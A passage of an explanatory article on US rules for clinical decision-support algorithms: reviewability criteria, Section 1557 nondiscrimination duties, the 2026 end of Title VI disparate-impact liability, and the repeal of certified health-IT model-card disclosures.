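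A small logistic regression can easily meet this criterion, since its developers can print the formula. But the recommended list does not include coefficients, so a well-documented flexible learner may qualify too. The criterion also concerns whether the developer intends clinicians to review recommendations, but that intention does not show that clinicians notice the wrong ones. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were shown the basis for biased predictions, and most of the harm remained.

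A formula that can be reviewed in principle may still be of little use in an emergency. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance treats time pressure and the level of automation as relevant to whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. This could matter for emergency admission models like those of Liu and colleagues, even though the models' coefficients are public.

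### The non-discrimination rule for decision support tools

A separate federal rule concerns the hospitals that use such tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include both neural networks and non-automated tools such as printed nomograms.

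The regulation also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

A hospital can quickly identify these inputs from a coefficient table. The original caesarean calculator and the first UTICalc clearly qualify, and so does almost every other clinical equation, because most include age. The cost algorithm would also qualify because it includes age and sex, but checking its inputs would not reveal the racial problem, which came from the outcome it predicted. The general prohibition still covers that problem, but a hospital would have to audit the algorithm's results to find it.

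These provisions survived the changes of 2025 and 2026, although their scope is now less certain. A federal court struck down the regulation's gender identity provisions in October 2025, and HHS (2026), the US health department, confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the other provisions remain in force. The section on decision support tools was still in the federal code in July 2026.

That month, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI to define the racial discrimination it prohibits, and its regulation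 borrows Title VI's enforcement procedures. An opinion article, Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act*, counts Section 1557 among the laws built on the disparate-impact model.

A hospital therefore still has to check which of its tools use race and reduce the risk those tools pose. It is less clear whether the department would act against a hospital whose tool disadvantages a group by accident, as the cost algorithm did. The department has said it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

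Hospitals will also lose a source of information about the tools they buy. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended population, training data, validation and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that a rule finalized in October 2026 abolishes these "model cards". The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for some amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

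The hospital will then still have to identify sensitive inputs, but the vendor will no longer have to disclose them to be certified. This hardly matters for a published logistic regression, because the inputs are in the formula. For a proprietary model, the hospital will have to get the list of inputs by contract or by asking, and it should ask for the exact definition of the outcome at the same time.
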